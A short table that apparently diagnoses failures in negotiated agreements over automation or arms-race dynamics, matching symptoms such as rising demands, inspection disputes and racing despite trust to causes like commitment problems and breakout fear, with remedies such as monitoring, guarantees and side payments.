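| One side's demands rise after each honest exchange of data | Commitment problem that the data are revealing | Limits on the automation itself, before further disclosure |
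| The sides agree on the terms but not on how often to inspect | Fear of a breakout | Cheaper monitoring and a faster response |
| Support fades during the agreement although nobody has cheated | A shrinking response window | Stricter detection standards each year, or an earlier end date |
| A side that seems strong hides its methods and asks what happens if the deal fails | Both problems together | Guarantees first, then disclosure to a third party |
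| Both sides know the facts and trust each other, but still prefer to race | No bargaining range | Duties that prevent more of the danger, or side payments |
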